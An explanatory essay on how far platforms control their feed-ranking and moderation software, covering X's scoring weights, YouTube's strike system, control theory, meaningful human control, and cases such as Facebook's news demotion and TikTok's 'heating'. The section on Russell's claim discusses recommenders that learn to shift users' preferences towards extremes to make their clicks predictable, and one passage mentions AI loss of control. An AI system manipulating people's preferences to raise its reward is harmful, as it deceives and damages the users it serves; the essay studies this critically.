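# Whether platform companies control their recommendation and moderation systems

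## How feeds are ranked and posts are moderated

Social media platforms such as YouTube, Facebook, TikTok and X let almost anyone publish, and they hold far more material than any user could look through. Platforms use two kinds of software to manage this material. A recommender system selects and orders the posts or videos that each user sees. A moderation system looks for posts and accounts that break the platform's rules, and removes or restricts them. The company that runs both systems is called the operator. Its owners, managers and engineers can change the software, but its staff look at only a small fraction of the decisions the software makes. People disagree about how much control this leaves the operator, and the disagreement depends on details of how the software works.

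In the 2000s, feeds on Facebook and Twitter needed little ranking and showed users what the accounts they followed had posted. Reshare buttons then let posts spread from person to person. In the 2010s, operators began to order feeds by how much they predicted each post would interest the user, with Twitter doing so in 2016. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan traced this shift in a 2023 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The shift's end point is a feed in which it hardly matters whom a user follows, and TikTok comes closest to it.

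Outsiders know the most about ranking at X, formerly Twitter, which published much of its code in 2023 and has released newer versions since. YouTube explains its moderation more fully than X does. The easiest way to trace how a video is ranked and moderated is therefore to follow it through X's feed and then through YouTube's checks, though other platforms differ in the details.

### From upload to feed

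Suppose a hobby cook uploads a ninety-second video on how to sharpen a kitchen knife. Each time a user opens the app, the software assembles a new list of posts, which may or may not include the video. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026) point out in *Agentic AI* that the largest platforms hold hundreds of millions of items, too many for one ranking model to evaluate at every request. A faster, less precise step therefore selects candidates first. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) report in *A Code-Level Audit of X* that this step gathers about 1,700 posts in the code X released in 2025. Some come from accounts the user follows and the rest from accounts the user doesn't follow.

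To find suitable posts by strangers, most large platforms use a two-tower model, which De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe as today's standard design. One neural network turns the user's record into a list of numbers, and a second does the same for each post. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products; a high total means a good match. Training adjusts both networks so that users match well with the kinds of posts they have engaged with before. The knife video's numbers will be close to those of other cooking and tool videos, so it can become a candidate for someone who watches those but has never heard of the cook. Filters then remove duplicates, posts that are too old, posts the user has already seen, and posts from accounts the user has blocked.

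A larger model then estimates how likely the user is to take each of a range of actions on every remaining candidate. Measurable actions such as watching, liking, commenting and sharing are called engagement. The description X (2026) published with its code lists fifteen, including negative ones such as muting the author or reporting the post. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog's reading of a later release, counts sixty. The model learns these probabilities from logs of past behaviour, without an engineer specifying that knife videos appeal to cooks. X claims to have removed every hand-made feature and most rules of thumb from this part of its system.

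These predictions are rough. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and even on TikTok the rate is only a little over 5%. The essay argues that the rates are low because individual people are hard to predict, but that the same models work well in aggregate, finding posts that will please a large crowd or a particular niche.

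The software now has to boil many probabilities down to one number, because a list needs an order. That number is the ranking score, and on X, as on Facebook, it is at its core a weighted sum:

S = w1·P(like) + w2·P(comment) + w3·P(share) + ...

Each P is a predicted probability and each w is a weight, a fixed number that says how much the action counts. X published a set of working weights in August 2026. As The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026) lists them, a like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, and copying the link to pass it on 20. Say that the model gives one viewer of the knife video a 4% chance of liking it, a 0.4% chance of replying and a 0.3% chance of copying the link (all three figures are invented). Leaving out the other actions, the score is

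S = 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.004 + 20 × 0.003 = 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.10.

In this example, a like is ten times as probable as a reply but adds no more to the score. The least probable of the three actions supplies more than half of the total. Predicted blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights and would lower the score. The weights apply to predictions about one viewer, not to counts of what people have already done. A single report therefore does not cancel a fixed number of likes, and the same video has a different score for each viewer.

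X then lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author. Otherwise, a user who likes one author could see little else, because every post by that author will tend to score well. X also adjusts the scores of posts from accounts that the viewer does not follow. In the 2025 code, Bekavac and Mayer found a default multiplier of 0.75 for these posts, which would lower the knife video's score from 0.10 to 0.075 for a viewer who does not follow the account that posted it. Lowering an item's score so that fewer people see it is a demotion, and the opposite is a boost. Antipov (2026) reported in the Russian trade press, in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, that the August 2026 code contains a boost for new authors.

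Finally, the software sorts the candidates by score, keeps the top of the list, runs a last check for deleted posts, spam and gore, and adds advertisements. The average X user sees only 20 to 30 posts a day in the feed, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*, so a small difference in score can determine whether people see a video.

The platform logs what the viewer then does and trains the next version of the model on those logs. This creates a feedback loop, because what the system shows users affects what they do, which in turn affects what it shows later. Users cannot engage with a post they never see, so when the knife video gets no likes from gardeners, the data alone cannot show whether they dislike it or never saw it.

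### What people set and what the model learns

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes the probabilities in the score as a forecast and the weights as the platform's judgment. Past behaviour can show how often people reply, but it cannot by itself settle how many likes a reply is worth. Someone at the company has to decide that, if only by choosing which result to tune the weights for. X's published weight for a reply was 13.5 in 2023 and 5.0 in August 2026. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* observed after the 2023 release that such changes are common across platforms.

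Adding the terms up is also a choice, though a less visible one. In a sum, a high enough chance of a like can always make up for having no chance of a reply. Li and Gao simulated X's 2023 ranking with posts about the 2024 US election and tested an alternative in which a post's score counted in full only if its predicted replies and quotes reached a threshold. At the stricter settings, the share of exposure going to posts that linked to unreliable sources fell by about 8%. Keeping the sum but changing the weights to those of 2026 made no significant difference to the gap between reliable and unreliable sources. This was a simulation, and the threshold did not help against individual misleading claims, but the results suggest that how a formula combines its terms can matter more than the weights it gives them.

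Engineers used to set far more by hand. Facebook's 2010 formula, EdgeRank, multiplied a hand-written measure of how close the user was to the poster by a hand-set weight for the type of item (higher for photos than for plain text, for instance), and lowered the score as the item aged. Machine learning replaced most of that, and Facebook's 2018 formula already had the weighted-sum form shown above. As a result, the operator now has fewer settings to adjust, and each one affects every kind of post at once.

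Operators want advertising revenue, users who are content enough to come back and, in some cases, a healthier public debate. They can't measure any of these from showing one video to one person, but the software can record likes and seconds watched for every item it displays. Ranking systems therefore optimise engagement as a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of a goal that nobody can measure directly.

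A proxy can diverge from the goal it is meant to measure. YouTube ranked videos largely by clicks until about 2012, and uploaders learned to attract clicks with misleading or sexualised thumbnails. The company then switched to watch time. Gamba and colleagues suggest that it did so because watch time was better evidence that people found a video worth finishing, and because longer sessions leave room for more advertisements. They think both explanations may be true. It remains unresolved whether watch time tracks satisfaction any better than clicks did. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a similar problem in advertising, where click rates are tiny. If one person in a thousand clicks on a picture of toenail fungus, the software counts a success and doesn't record the disgust of the others.

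To learn what a new weight or rule does, engineers run an A/B test. They randomly assign users to two groups, leave group A's feeds unchanged and give group B the altered version. After some days or weeks, they compare the groups on measures such as time spent, posts reported or users who came back. Because users were assigned at random, a difference larger than chance would normally produce is good evidence that the change had an effect.

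### From upload to penalty

Moderation of the knife video begins before ranking. According to YouTube's help pages, automated systems scan a video as soon as the user tries to publish it. One check computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint of the file, and looks for it in a store of fingerprints from banned videos. If the software finds a match, it can remove the upload without further review, because the company has already judged that file. The cook's video is new, so it matches nothing.

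Operators screen new material with classifiers, which are models that engineers train on examples of permitted and forbidden content. A classifier typically estimates the probability that an item breaks a certain rule. For example, a classifier for violent content might give 0.40 to a close-up video of a hand moving along a blade (this figure and the thresholds that follow are invented). The operator has to set a threshold for action, and often sets two. The software might remove a video by itself above 0.98 and send it to a person between 0.60 and 0.98. YouTube publishes no such numbers, but it says that flagged content generally goes to trained reviewers unless the system has a high degree of certainty, as with spam and re-uploads.

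Some decisions will be wrong wherever the thresholds are set. A false positive is an item or account that the operator penalises although it broke no rule, as the knife video would be if it were removed. Precision is the share of penalised items that had broken a rule. Recall is the share of all rule-breaking items that the system caught. Raising a threshold usually improves precision and lowers recall, because the software then acts only on the clearest cases and lets more of the doubtful ones through. The base rate is the share of all items that break a rule, and it affects how many false positives a classifier produces for each rule-breaking item it catches.

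YouTube publishes the Violative View Rate, a measure related to the base rate. Staff draw a sample of viewed videos, reviewers judge each one, and the company uses the results to estimate the share of views that went to videos it should have removed. The measure excludes spam and live streams. It counts views of videos that were on the site, so it differs from the share of uploads that break a rule. YouTube's stated margin of error does not cover reviewers' mistakes.

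Users can also flag videos, and YouTube received over 30 million flags from people in the last three months of 2017. YouTube says a user's flag never removes a video by itself. A reviewer checks the flagged video against all the rules and is supposed to leave up material with an educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purpose.

If the reviewer decides against the cook, YouTube removes the video and, for a first violation, sends a warning. The next violation brings a strike, which stops the channel from posting for a week. A second strike stops it for two weeks. After three strikes within 90 days, YouTube terminates the channel, permanently removing it and everything on it. YouTube can also terminate a channel immediately for one case of severe abuse, or because the whole account serves a forbidden purpose such as impersonation. The owner can appeal a removal, strike or termination,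 unless YouTube removed the video on privacy grounds. YouTube says a human reviewer then looks at the case again and upholds or reverses the decision, and that this second decision is final.

### Where ranking and moderation meet

Platforms have many options between leaving a video alone and taking it down, and in these cases the moderation and recommendation systems both act on the same video. YouTube, for example, may judge a video to be borderline, keep it on the site behind a warning, and exclude it from the suggestions beside other videos. Anyone with the link can still watch it, but few people will come across it.

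A platform can also demote a post by degrees, by feeding a classifier's output into the ranking. The knife video's classifier score of 0.40 is too low for removal or even review, but it could halve the video's ranking score from 0.10 to 0.05 and drop it below hundreds of competitors. Reach doesn't necessarily fall in proportion to the cut. In a simple simulation for the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, a 10% reduction in the chance that a user would see a post left its reach almost unchanged, while a 20% reduction cut its reach to about a tenth. Fewer viewers mean fewer chances of a reshare, and below a certain point the chain of reshares stops. The exact percentages apply to that simplified model, not to any real platform.

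On X, the line between ranking and moderation has blurred further. The 2025 code introduced Grok, a large language model (a system trained on text to interpret and produce language), to help moderate, label and rank posts. Bekavac and Mayer traced each decision in that code from the finished feed back to its sources and found 13 points where the code relies on a model, list or setting that X had not released. Most of what decides filtering and ranking was in these unreleased parts. The August 2026 release filled part of the gap with working weights and filters, but the Grok systems that predict whether a post breaks a rule remain private. Kumari reports in *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* that X withheld them because, it says, spammers would use them to get round the rules. Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes.

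Users have difficulty telling when a platform has demoted their posts, because reach varies a great deal anyway and a demoted post still looks normal on the user's own page. In August 2026, X began a pilot that shows a randomly chosen group of users which visibility labels its systems have put on their accounts and recent posts. Eligible accounts must be at least a year old and have posted ten times in the previous month.

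## What it means for a company to control such a system

A platform company can change every weight, filter and threshold in its ranking and moderation software. Whether that counts as control depends on which ability "control" refers to, and people who argue about platforms use the word for at least four.

### Four abilities

A company controls a system's output if it can change what the system shows or removes in the direction it chooses. For example, a company has this control if it sets out to halve the political news in its feeds and the amount then falls by about half. The same company controls only the output if it doesn't know whether its users will now read less news or find it elsewhere, runs no checks that would reveal a filter misclassifying recipes as politics, and employs nobody to restore posts the filter removed by mistake.

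Control over effects is the ability to foresee and bring about what a change does to users, to creators and to the later behaviour of the system. It usually depends on control over output, but a company can have it without that control. For example, a company might rent its ranking and moderation from a supplier and be unable to adjust the ranking, diagnose it or overturn a removal. If it owns the app around the feed and knows from long trials that a reminder after forty minutes cuts daily use by a tenth, it can still reduce use by that amount by turning the reminder on.

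Fault detection and repair is the ability to notice that a system is not doing what its makers intended, find the cause and correct it. Engineers who run another firm's recommender under licence might have only this kind of control. They might notice within an hour that posts in Welsh have vanished from the feeds, trace the loss to a broken language filter and fix it. But the licence forbids them to change the ranking, so they can only restore the system to its existing specification. They may know nothing about how the feed affects Welsh speakers, and the other firm handles appeals.

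Control over single decisions is the ability to make each removal or termination follow the stated rules, and to reverse those that do not. A small company could have this control if its staff checked every removal by hand, even if a regulator wrote the rules and nobody on the staff could adjust the purchased model that ranks the feed. If the company's classifier kept flagging videos about sharpening knives, the staff would restore each one. But they would not find out why it flags them, so the next person to post one would have the same problem, and the staff would not know how the delays affect people who post such videos.

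All four abilities come in degrees. Speed matters because a repair that takes an hour protects far more people than one that takes a month. An operator may also have an ability on one part of its platform and lack it on another.

### The off switch

Operators can also turn a system off. A company can stop ranking posts and list them by time, or stop its classifiers and let everything through. This would end any fault in the software, and it guarantees that a recommender cannot keep running against the operator's will. But most problems call for something between leaving the system on and turning it off.

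The threat to use it is also weak when the business depends on the system. Narayanan argues in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that a mainstream platform under competitive pressure cannot realistically offer only a chronological feed. By 2016, before Instagram ranked its feed, users were missing 70% of the posts in it, and the number of users has since grown about fivefold. Accounts with large followings also still gain more followers when posts are listed by time. An operator that turned ranking off would thus replace one set of effects with another and risk losing users to a rival.

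Switching off a single component is more useful, because engineers can withdraw a faulty filter or return to last week's model while the rest of the platform runs. But they first have to know which component is at fault.

### States, inputs and outputs

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems as they change, offers a stricter way to put the question. A system's state is everything about its present condition that affects what it does next. Inputs are what the controller can do to the system, and outputs are what the controller can measure. A system is observable if the controller can work out its state from a record of inputs and outputs. It is controllable if some series of inputs will take it from any state to any other in a finite time. A room with a heater and a cooler but no thermometer is controllable but not observable. If it had only a thermometer,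 it would be observable but not controllable.

Controllability promises less than the everyday word "control". It means that the right inputs exist, not that anyone knows them.

De Pasquale and colleagues describe a platform in these terms as three coupled systems: the users, the creators and the recommender. Each has a state x and an output y. For a user u who receives recommendations from a recommender r, the equations are

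x_u(t+1) = f_u(x_u(t), y_r(t))

y_u(t) = g_u(x_u(t), y_r(t)).

The first line means that a user's next state depends on their current state and on what the recommender shows them. The second means that what the user does now depends on the same two things. Creators and the recommender have equations of the same form. What users do is also an input to the recommender, which closes the feedback loop.

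A small example from the same article makes the equations concrete. A user's opinion on one topic is a number x between 0 and 1, and each recommended item takes a stance r on the same scale. Every item pulls the opinion towards its stance:

x(t+1) = (1 − α)·x(t) + α·r(t),

where α is the strength of the pull. A recommender that wants engagement shows items with r = 1 to everyone above 0.5 and items with r = 0 to everyone else. Take α = 0.2 and two users who start almost in agreement, at 0.55 and 0.45. After one step they stand at 0.64 and 0.36, and after ten at about 0.95 and 0.05. When the recommender picks a random stance in a fifth of cases instead, opinions move about in the middle of the scale and the gap between groups is smaller. In the authors' simulations, more variety also meant less engagement.

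In this example, the user's opinion is controllable within limits. An operator free to choose r can move a user from 0.55 to 0.60 with a single item of stance 0.8, since 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.60, and can reach any other value short of the extremes with enough items. Whether the opinion is observable depends on which items the operator shows. The article assumes for simplicity that engagement is proportional to x times r. The operator can then calculate x exactly from engagement with an item of r = 1. An item with r = 0 produces no engagement from anybody, so the operator can't use the log to tell a user at 0.4 from one at 0.1. The engagement-seeking rule shows items with r = 0 to everyone at or below 0.5, so an operator following it learns nothing about how their opinions differ.

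Real users are harder to observe because people also engage with posts that offend them, as De Pasquale and colleagues note. An angry reply and an approving one can look the same in a log. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study that found that X's ranking wrongly treats outrage as interest. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) trace the difficulty to the industry-wide assumption that what people do reveals what they want. They argue that a company that cared only about its users' happiness could still build a feed that users regret, because it would be relying on the wrong evidence.

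Experiments provide some of the missing information. But the Knight First Amendment Institute essay points out that companies can seldom run an A/B test for six months, so gradual shifts in users are hard to attribute to any one change to the system. Harm to a whole society is even harder to detect. If a feed damages an election, it affects users in both groups of the test, so comparing the groups shows no difference.

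Creators have states too, and an operator that ignores them can make its users worse off. De Pasquale and colleagues give an example with 210 users, of whom 200 like one creator and ten strongly prefer another. If the recommender gives everyone their favourite, the niche creator receives less than 5% of all exposure. They suppose that creators tend to leave when their exposure falls below 10%. The niche creator leaves, and the value of the ten users' best remaining option falls from 0.9 to 0.2, even though each recommendation was the best available at the time. A guaranteed minimum of exposure would have kept the creator on the platform, but it would have somewhat reduced the other users' immediate satisfaction.

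These simulations are deliberately simple, and the paper does not claim that real platforms behave like them. According to the paper, recommender systems run on far less reliable models than engineers use in classical control, and tested models of how users change are scarce. An engineer would need such a model to prove that a real platform is observable or controllable.

### Tracking and tracing

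Philosophers have approached control by asking what must be true of a system for people to be fairly held responsible for what it does. Debates about autonomous weapons produced the phrase "meaningful human control", and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) set two conditions for it in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They argue that having a person in the process is not enough. Someone who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on controls very little, and the same is largely true of a moderator who confirms whatever the classifier flags.

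The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the facts that bear on them, so that its behaviour would differ accordingly if either were different. The paper illustrates a failure with software that sorted photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. The software was almost always right, but it relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. A moderation classifier that recognises violence by the presence of a blade has the same defect. It catches films of stabbings, as intended, but also films of a cook sharpening a knife. Good results on familiar material therefore do not establish that a system meets the tracking condition. The paper accepts that no system will respond correctly every time, so somebody has to decide how much reliability is enough for the purpose.

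The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want the condition to ensure that somebody can prevent an accident and has a reason to, as well as that somebody can be blamed afterwards.

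Neither condition specifies whose reasons the system should track. They may be those of its designers, its operators or a legislature, and the authors expect people to disagree about which are relevant. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, found the framework too ambiguous for designers to apply without further work.

### Unwilling, manipulated or out of control

A company has lost control of its system, in one of the four senses, when it tries to do something with the system and cannot. If it could succeed but prefers not to try, it is unwilling, and critics should object to its choices. Users see the same feed in either case. A serious attempt would show whether the company is unable or unwilling, and if it never makes one, it remains unknown which is true.

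Outsiders can also manipulate a system. De Pasquale and colleagues mention click farms, businesses that sell fake engagement, which profit because platforms reward posts that do well early. The ranking then works as its engineers designed it, but on false information. The operator loses control only if it cannot detect the fake engagement or cannot stop it from affecting the feed, so a spam campaign that staff remove within the hour is not a loss of control.

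The International AI Safety Report, written for governments by experts from many countries, uses "loss of control" to mean something more drastic, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. *If We Succeed*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), describes how this could happen. People give a highly capable machine a fixed objective that leaves out some of what they care about, and the machine acts in advance to make sure nobody prevents it from achieving that objective. A feed whose effects surprise its engineers may also have a badly chosen objective, but the engineers can still edit, retrain or stop the software.

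### Three test cases

A firm that can change every weight in its ranking formula but predict none of the results has access to the system but lacks control even over its output, because it can't choose a direction. It can raise the weight on replies, for example, but cannot say whether the feed will then contain more arguments or more birthday greetings. If it can predict which posts will rise but not what users will do in response, it controls the output but not the effects. Narayanan places the large platforms roughly in this position, crediting them with almost complete control over what they recommend and their engineers with very little control over the consequences. In control theory, a solution can exist even if nobody at the firm knows how to find it. The tracing condition, however, fails as long as no one at the firm is in a position to understand what the system may do.

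Suppose a harmful owner wants to bury reports of a rival's good works, and the feed does so promptly and without error. The owner has all four abilities. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a commander who carries out an unlawful attack by knowingly using a weapon that cannot comply with the laws of war. They conclude that the weapon is under meaningful human control because it follows the commander's reasons, bad as they are, and that the commander is plainly to blame. By the same reasoning, the owner has meaningful control of the feed and is to blame for burying the reports.

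One objection is that, under the same account, a driverless car should follow society's traffic rules, not a driver's private version of them. If the public has a comparable claim on feeds, then the relevant reasons are society's rather than the owner's, and a system that obeys the owner fails the tracking condition. But society's reasons are the right test of whether anyone controls the company, and whether the company controls its system still depends on the owner's reasons.

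In the third case, an engineer can override the ranking, for example by multiplying one account's scores by ten, and no report to the board of directors would reveal it. The operator includes both her and the board, so the operator as a whole controls the output, while the board has only as much control as she allows it. If she understands the system and accepts that she will have to answer for it, the tracing condition holds, even though the directors know nothing. If she thinks the directors are responsible, and they think the software simply carries out their policy, then nobody both understands the system and accepts responsibility for it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe the same gap between programmers who know a weapon's limits and commanders who overestimate it. The gap would narrow if the directors read a log of overrides and could understand it.

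### Russell's claim about predictable users

Russell's best-known remark about social media concerns a subtler loss of control. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he considers software that maximises the chance that people click on what it presents. He contends that such software does better by changing what people like than by learning it: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable in what they click on, so the software can get more clicks by pushing users towards extremes. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences.

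The argument depends on the system taking later clicks into account, not just the next one. Suppose, with invented figures, that a feed shows a user one post a day for 100 days. She clicks on 30% of posts that suit her present tastes, so showing her only those yields 30 clicks. She clicks on only 20% of partisan posts at first, but after twenty days of them her tastes narrow and she clicks on 60%, which yields 20 × 0.2 + 80 × 0.6 = 52 clicks in total. A system that ranks each post by its own chance of a click would never start showing her the partisan posts, because on the first day their chance is 20% rather than 30%. Reinforcement learning, which trains software to maximise its reward over a whole series of actions, could learn to show them.

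Russell later worked with Micah Carroll, Anca Dragan and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on a model of the process. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, reports their finding that certain recommenders try to manipulate users' preferences, beliefs and mood. The team used records of past behaviour to predict how people's tastes would shift under a recommender that nobody had yet deployed, and compared those shifts with how tastes would have developed without a recommender. Ordinary engagement measures miss the difference, because a system that had completely changed a user's tastes would still score well as long as the user kept clicking. In simulation, when the team limited a recommender to shifts it had defined as safe, the recommender still produced engagement and did not make users more predictable. The work shows that the mechanism is possible and that designers could guard against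 it. It can't show how far real people change, because the modellers decided how the simulated users' tastes would shift.

It is much less certain that systems on real platforms change users' preferences to make them more predictable. The pseudonymous zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepted the argument in principle but doubted that existing systems did this. zdgroff reasoned that making a person more predictable is hard, and that any gain might be too small to notice beside random variation and the larger gain from showing people what they already click on. A commenter offered a simpler explanation, that people click on extreme political posts, so the software shows them more, and some become more extreme as a result. Another commenter replied that the software's intentions don't matter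 if training favours whatever raises the score. The first answered that one can still ask whether changing people's preferences had raised it.

Public evidence about the software favours the simpler explanation, though not decisively. De Pasquale and colleagues describe reinforcement learning for recommendation as largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. The one example found in the forum discussion was at Facebook, which had tried it on notifications, but the commenter who found it could not tell whether a short-sighted method would have done as well. Planning could also enter through the engineers, even if the software itself does not plan. If they keep whichever version of a feed brings the most people back after several weeks, they could choose one that narrows tastes without knowing why it brought people back.

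*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, a randomised experiment on Twitter's feed, found that the ranking amplified posts hostile to political opponents, compared with a chronological feed. Users did not prefer the political posts it selected. Both explanations predict this, because the experiment measured what the feed showed and how people felt about it, not whether their clicks became easier to predict. A commenter in the forum discussion proposed a sharper test, in which the software would choose between a post that people are likely to click on and one that fewer would click on but that would polarise those who did. Only a system that gains from changing people would be expected to choose the second. The commenter did not know whether such a test was practical.

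Extreme opinions among users would not show whether the software plans ahead, either. In De Pasquale and colleagues' example, a rule that matches each item to the user's current opinion drives opinions to 0.95 and 0.05 without looking ahead. An operator that did not foresee this lacks control over the system's effects in either case, but the fix depends on the cause. If the software plans ahead, engineers can shorten the period over which it counts its reward. If it only follows clicks, shortening that period changes nothing, and they have to mix in other posts or stop treating every click as a success.

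## How far companies can change what their feeds show

Changing what a feed shows is easier than predicting how the feed will affect people. In several cases, a company announced or admitted such a change, and outsiders could check at least part of the result. The largest involved news on Facebook.

### News on Facebook

In February 2021, Facebook announced that it would test a feed with less news and political content. It widened the tests that August and had applied the change worldwide by July 2022. In April 2023 it added further limits, such as no longer showing users several political posts in a row. Meta, which owns Facebook, announced in January 2025 that it was ending the policy.

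In *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024*, Talaga, Wertz and colleagues (2025) measured the visibility of news on Facebook. They collected 5.2 million posts that 40 national US news organisations published between January 2016 and February 2025, along with the 7.9 billion reactions, such as likes, that users gave those posts. They had no access to Facebook's internal records of what each user saw, so they used reactions as a stand-in for visibility, after checking them against view counts. But reactions can also fall for reasons unrelated to ranking, such as publishers posting less, or users leaving Facebook or tiring of news.

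Publishers shared a roughly stable number of news posts throughout, and weekly changes in posting had almost no correlation with weekly changes in reactions. To find out whether users had become less active in general, the team collected posts from 21 large pages unrelated to news, including those of Walmart, Chipotle, Netflix and the National Football League. Reactions to news and to these other pages rose and fell roughly in proportion until early 2021, then diverged. By the low point of 2023 and 2024, average reactions to a news post had fallen by about 78%, while reactions to the other pages had risen by the same percentage.

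This comparison is called difference-in-differences. If reactions to news halve while reactions to other pages stay level, the estimated effect of the policy is a halving. If both halve, the estimate is zero, because something has probably affected the whole platform. The method assumes that the two groups would have kept moving in proportion without the policy, and the years before 2021 support that. It also assumes that the policy did not affect the other pages, which is less certain. A feed with fewer news posts has more room for posts from Walmart and the NFL, so the policy may have caused part of their gain, and the comparison may exaggerate the loss to news.

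Even without that comparison, the fall is so large that it is hard to attribute to other causes. Talaga and colleagues cite surveys in which the share of Americans who get news on Facebook rose from 28% to 32% after 2021. Traffic to the news organisations' own websites stayed fairly steady, and people did not share less news on other platforms.

The 78% figure depends on the starting point. Posts averaged about 2,400 reactions between April 2020 and March 2021, when a presidential election raised the numbers, and about 520 from June 2023. Compared with the two years before that election period, when the average was about 1,550, the fall is roughly two-thirds.

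Talaga and colleagues also tried to link the decline to particular decisions. They used a statistical program to find the dates when the pattern of reactions changed, and only then looked for matching announcements. The two sharpest drops came in April 2022, shortly before Meta extended the policy to more users, and in June 2023, between a further tightening and Meta's ban on news in Canada. The match in dates is weak evidence by itself, because the team counted 399 relevant announcements over nine years, or about one every eight days, so almost any date will fall close to one. The researchers accept that they cannot attribute a given drop to any single change. The divergence between news pages and other pages is much better evidence that the policy as a whole worked.

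Trustworthy outlets lost reach too. The team sorted the 40 organisations into three groups using quality ratings from sources such as NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites. Low-quality outlets had drawn the most reactions per post, especially around elections, and they fell furthest, but by 2023 all three groups were at similarly low levels. This fits Meta's announced policy of reducing news and political content generally. The policy was poorly suited to reducing only unreliable news. Facebook could target such news more narrowly when it chose to, as it did in November 2020 with a temporary change that reduced daily visits to low-quality publishers.

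When Meta ended the policy, reactions to news rose again, from about 630 per post to about 1,190, still only half the 2020 level. The estimated start of the rise is 9 December 2024, a month before Meta's announcement, but the margin of error includes the announcement. Only low- and medium-quality outlets gained reactions. The data end five weeks after the announcement, and Donald Trump returned to the presidency during those weeks, which would have drawn attention to news however the feed ranked it. Talaga and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the rebound came from the feed.

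### Borderline videos on YouTube

YouTube made a similar change to a narrower category. In January 2019 it announced that it would recommend fewer borderline videos, which come close to breaking its rules, but would leave them on the site. Its examples included videos promoting miracle cures or claiming that the Earth is flat. That December, the company reported an average drop of 70% in the time US users spent watching borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. Outsiders could not check this number, because only YouTube had the viewing records and the list of videos it had judged borderline.

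Marc Faddoul, Guillaume Chaslot and Hany Farid made their own measurement in *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos* (2020). They trained a classifier to recognise conspiracy videos and spent more than a year recording what YouTube recommended alongside videos from over a thousand news and information channels. Recommendations of conspiracy videos fell steeply until about May 2019 and then climbed part of the way back. At the end of the study they were about 40% less common than when YouTube announced its change.

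The two figures are compatible because they measure different things. The researchers counted recommendations of conspiracy videos, whereas YouTube counted minutes spent watching borderline videos, of which conspiracy videos are only one kind. The researchers also worked without logging in, so they could not see what YouTube recommended to people with a long history of watching conspiracy videos. Both measurements point to a large reduction, but only the researchers' measurement showed the partial recovery. A company can leave out such a recovery by reporting a single percentage at a time of its choosing.

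### Promoting chosen videos and accounts

TikTok staff have also chosen individual videos to promote, whereas demoting a category leaves the choice of individual posts to software. In January 2023, Forbes' *TikTok's Secret 'Heating' Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* described a practice that employees called heating, in which a staff member picks a video and the system places it in people's For You feeds until it has received a set number of views. Forbes relied on internal documents and on six current and former employees of TikTok and its parent company, ByteDance.

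Search Engine Land's *TikTok has a secret “Heating” (cheating?) button*, which summarised the investigation, reported that heated videos accounted for about 1% to 2% of all daily views. TikTok told the research firm Insider Intelligence (2023) that heated content made up about 0.002% of the videos in For You feeds, and that only a few people, all based in the United States, could approve videos for promotion there. No outsider has measured either figure. TikTok's figure appears to be a share of videos, while the internal figure of 1% to 2% is a share of views. If both are right and cover the same feeds, the average heated video received between 500 and 1,000 times as many views as the average video. If TikTok was instead counting each appearance in a feed, the two figures conflict.

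TikTok confirmed that heating existed. Search Engine Journal reported that its stated purpose was to introduce users to celebrities and emerging creators. Employees told Forbes that heating also had a commercial purpose, because high view counts made influencers and brands keener to work with TikTok. TheWrap's *That Was Easy! TikTok Making Videos Go Viral* reports that some employees broke the rules by heating their own or their spouses' accounts. In those cases employees controlled what the feed showed, but the managers who had set the rules did not.

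A month later, Twitter used an override to benefit Elon Musk, its chief executive, who had bought the company in autumn 2022. On the evening of the Super Bowl in February 2023, Twitter displayed a tweet by President Joe Biden about 29 million times and a similar tweet by Musk about 9.1 million times. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* reported, from internal documents and interviews with insiders, that Musk flew back to California that night and put about 80 people to work on the problem. His deputies had told the engineers that they would lose their jobs if they did not fix it.

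By Monday afternoon, according to Platformer, the engineers had made three changes. Musk's tweets skipped the filters that normally screen posts for quality. They were exempt from the rule that stops one author from filling a feed. And the software multiplied their ranking score by 1,000, so a score of 0.10, like that of the knife video, would become 100, far above anything else on the list. Employees called this a "power user multiplier", and it applied only to Musk. People who opened the app that day found a dozen or more of his tweets and replies.

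Multiplying a post's score by 1,000 increases its views by a smaller factor, because a post cannot rise higher than first place and only people who open the app can see it. Timothy Graham, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, had been collecting the view counts of Musk's tweets. He found that impressions rose by 737%, to more than eight times their earlier level, in the hours when the change reportedly took place, according to *Twitter data appears to support claims new algorithm inflated reach* (Nickels, 2023). Musk's daily impressions nearly tripled.

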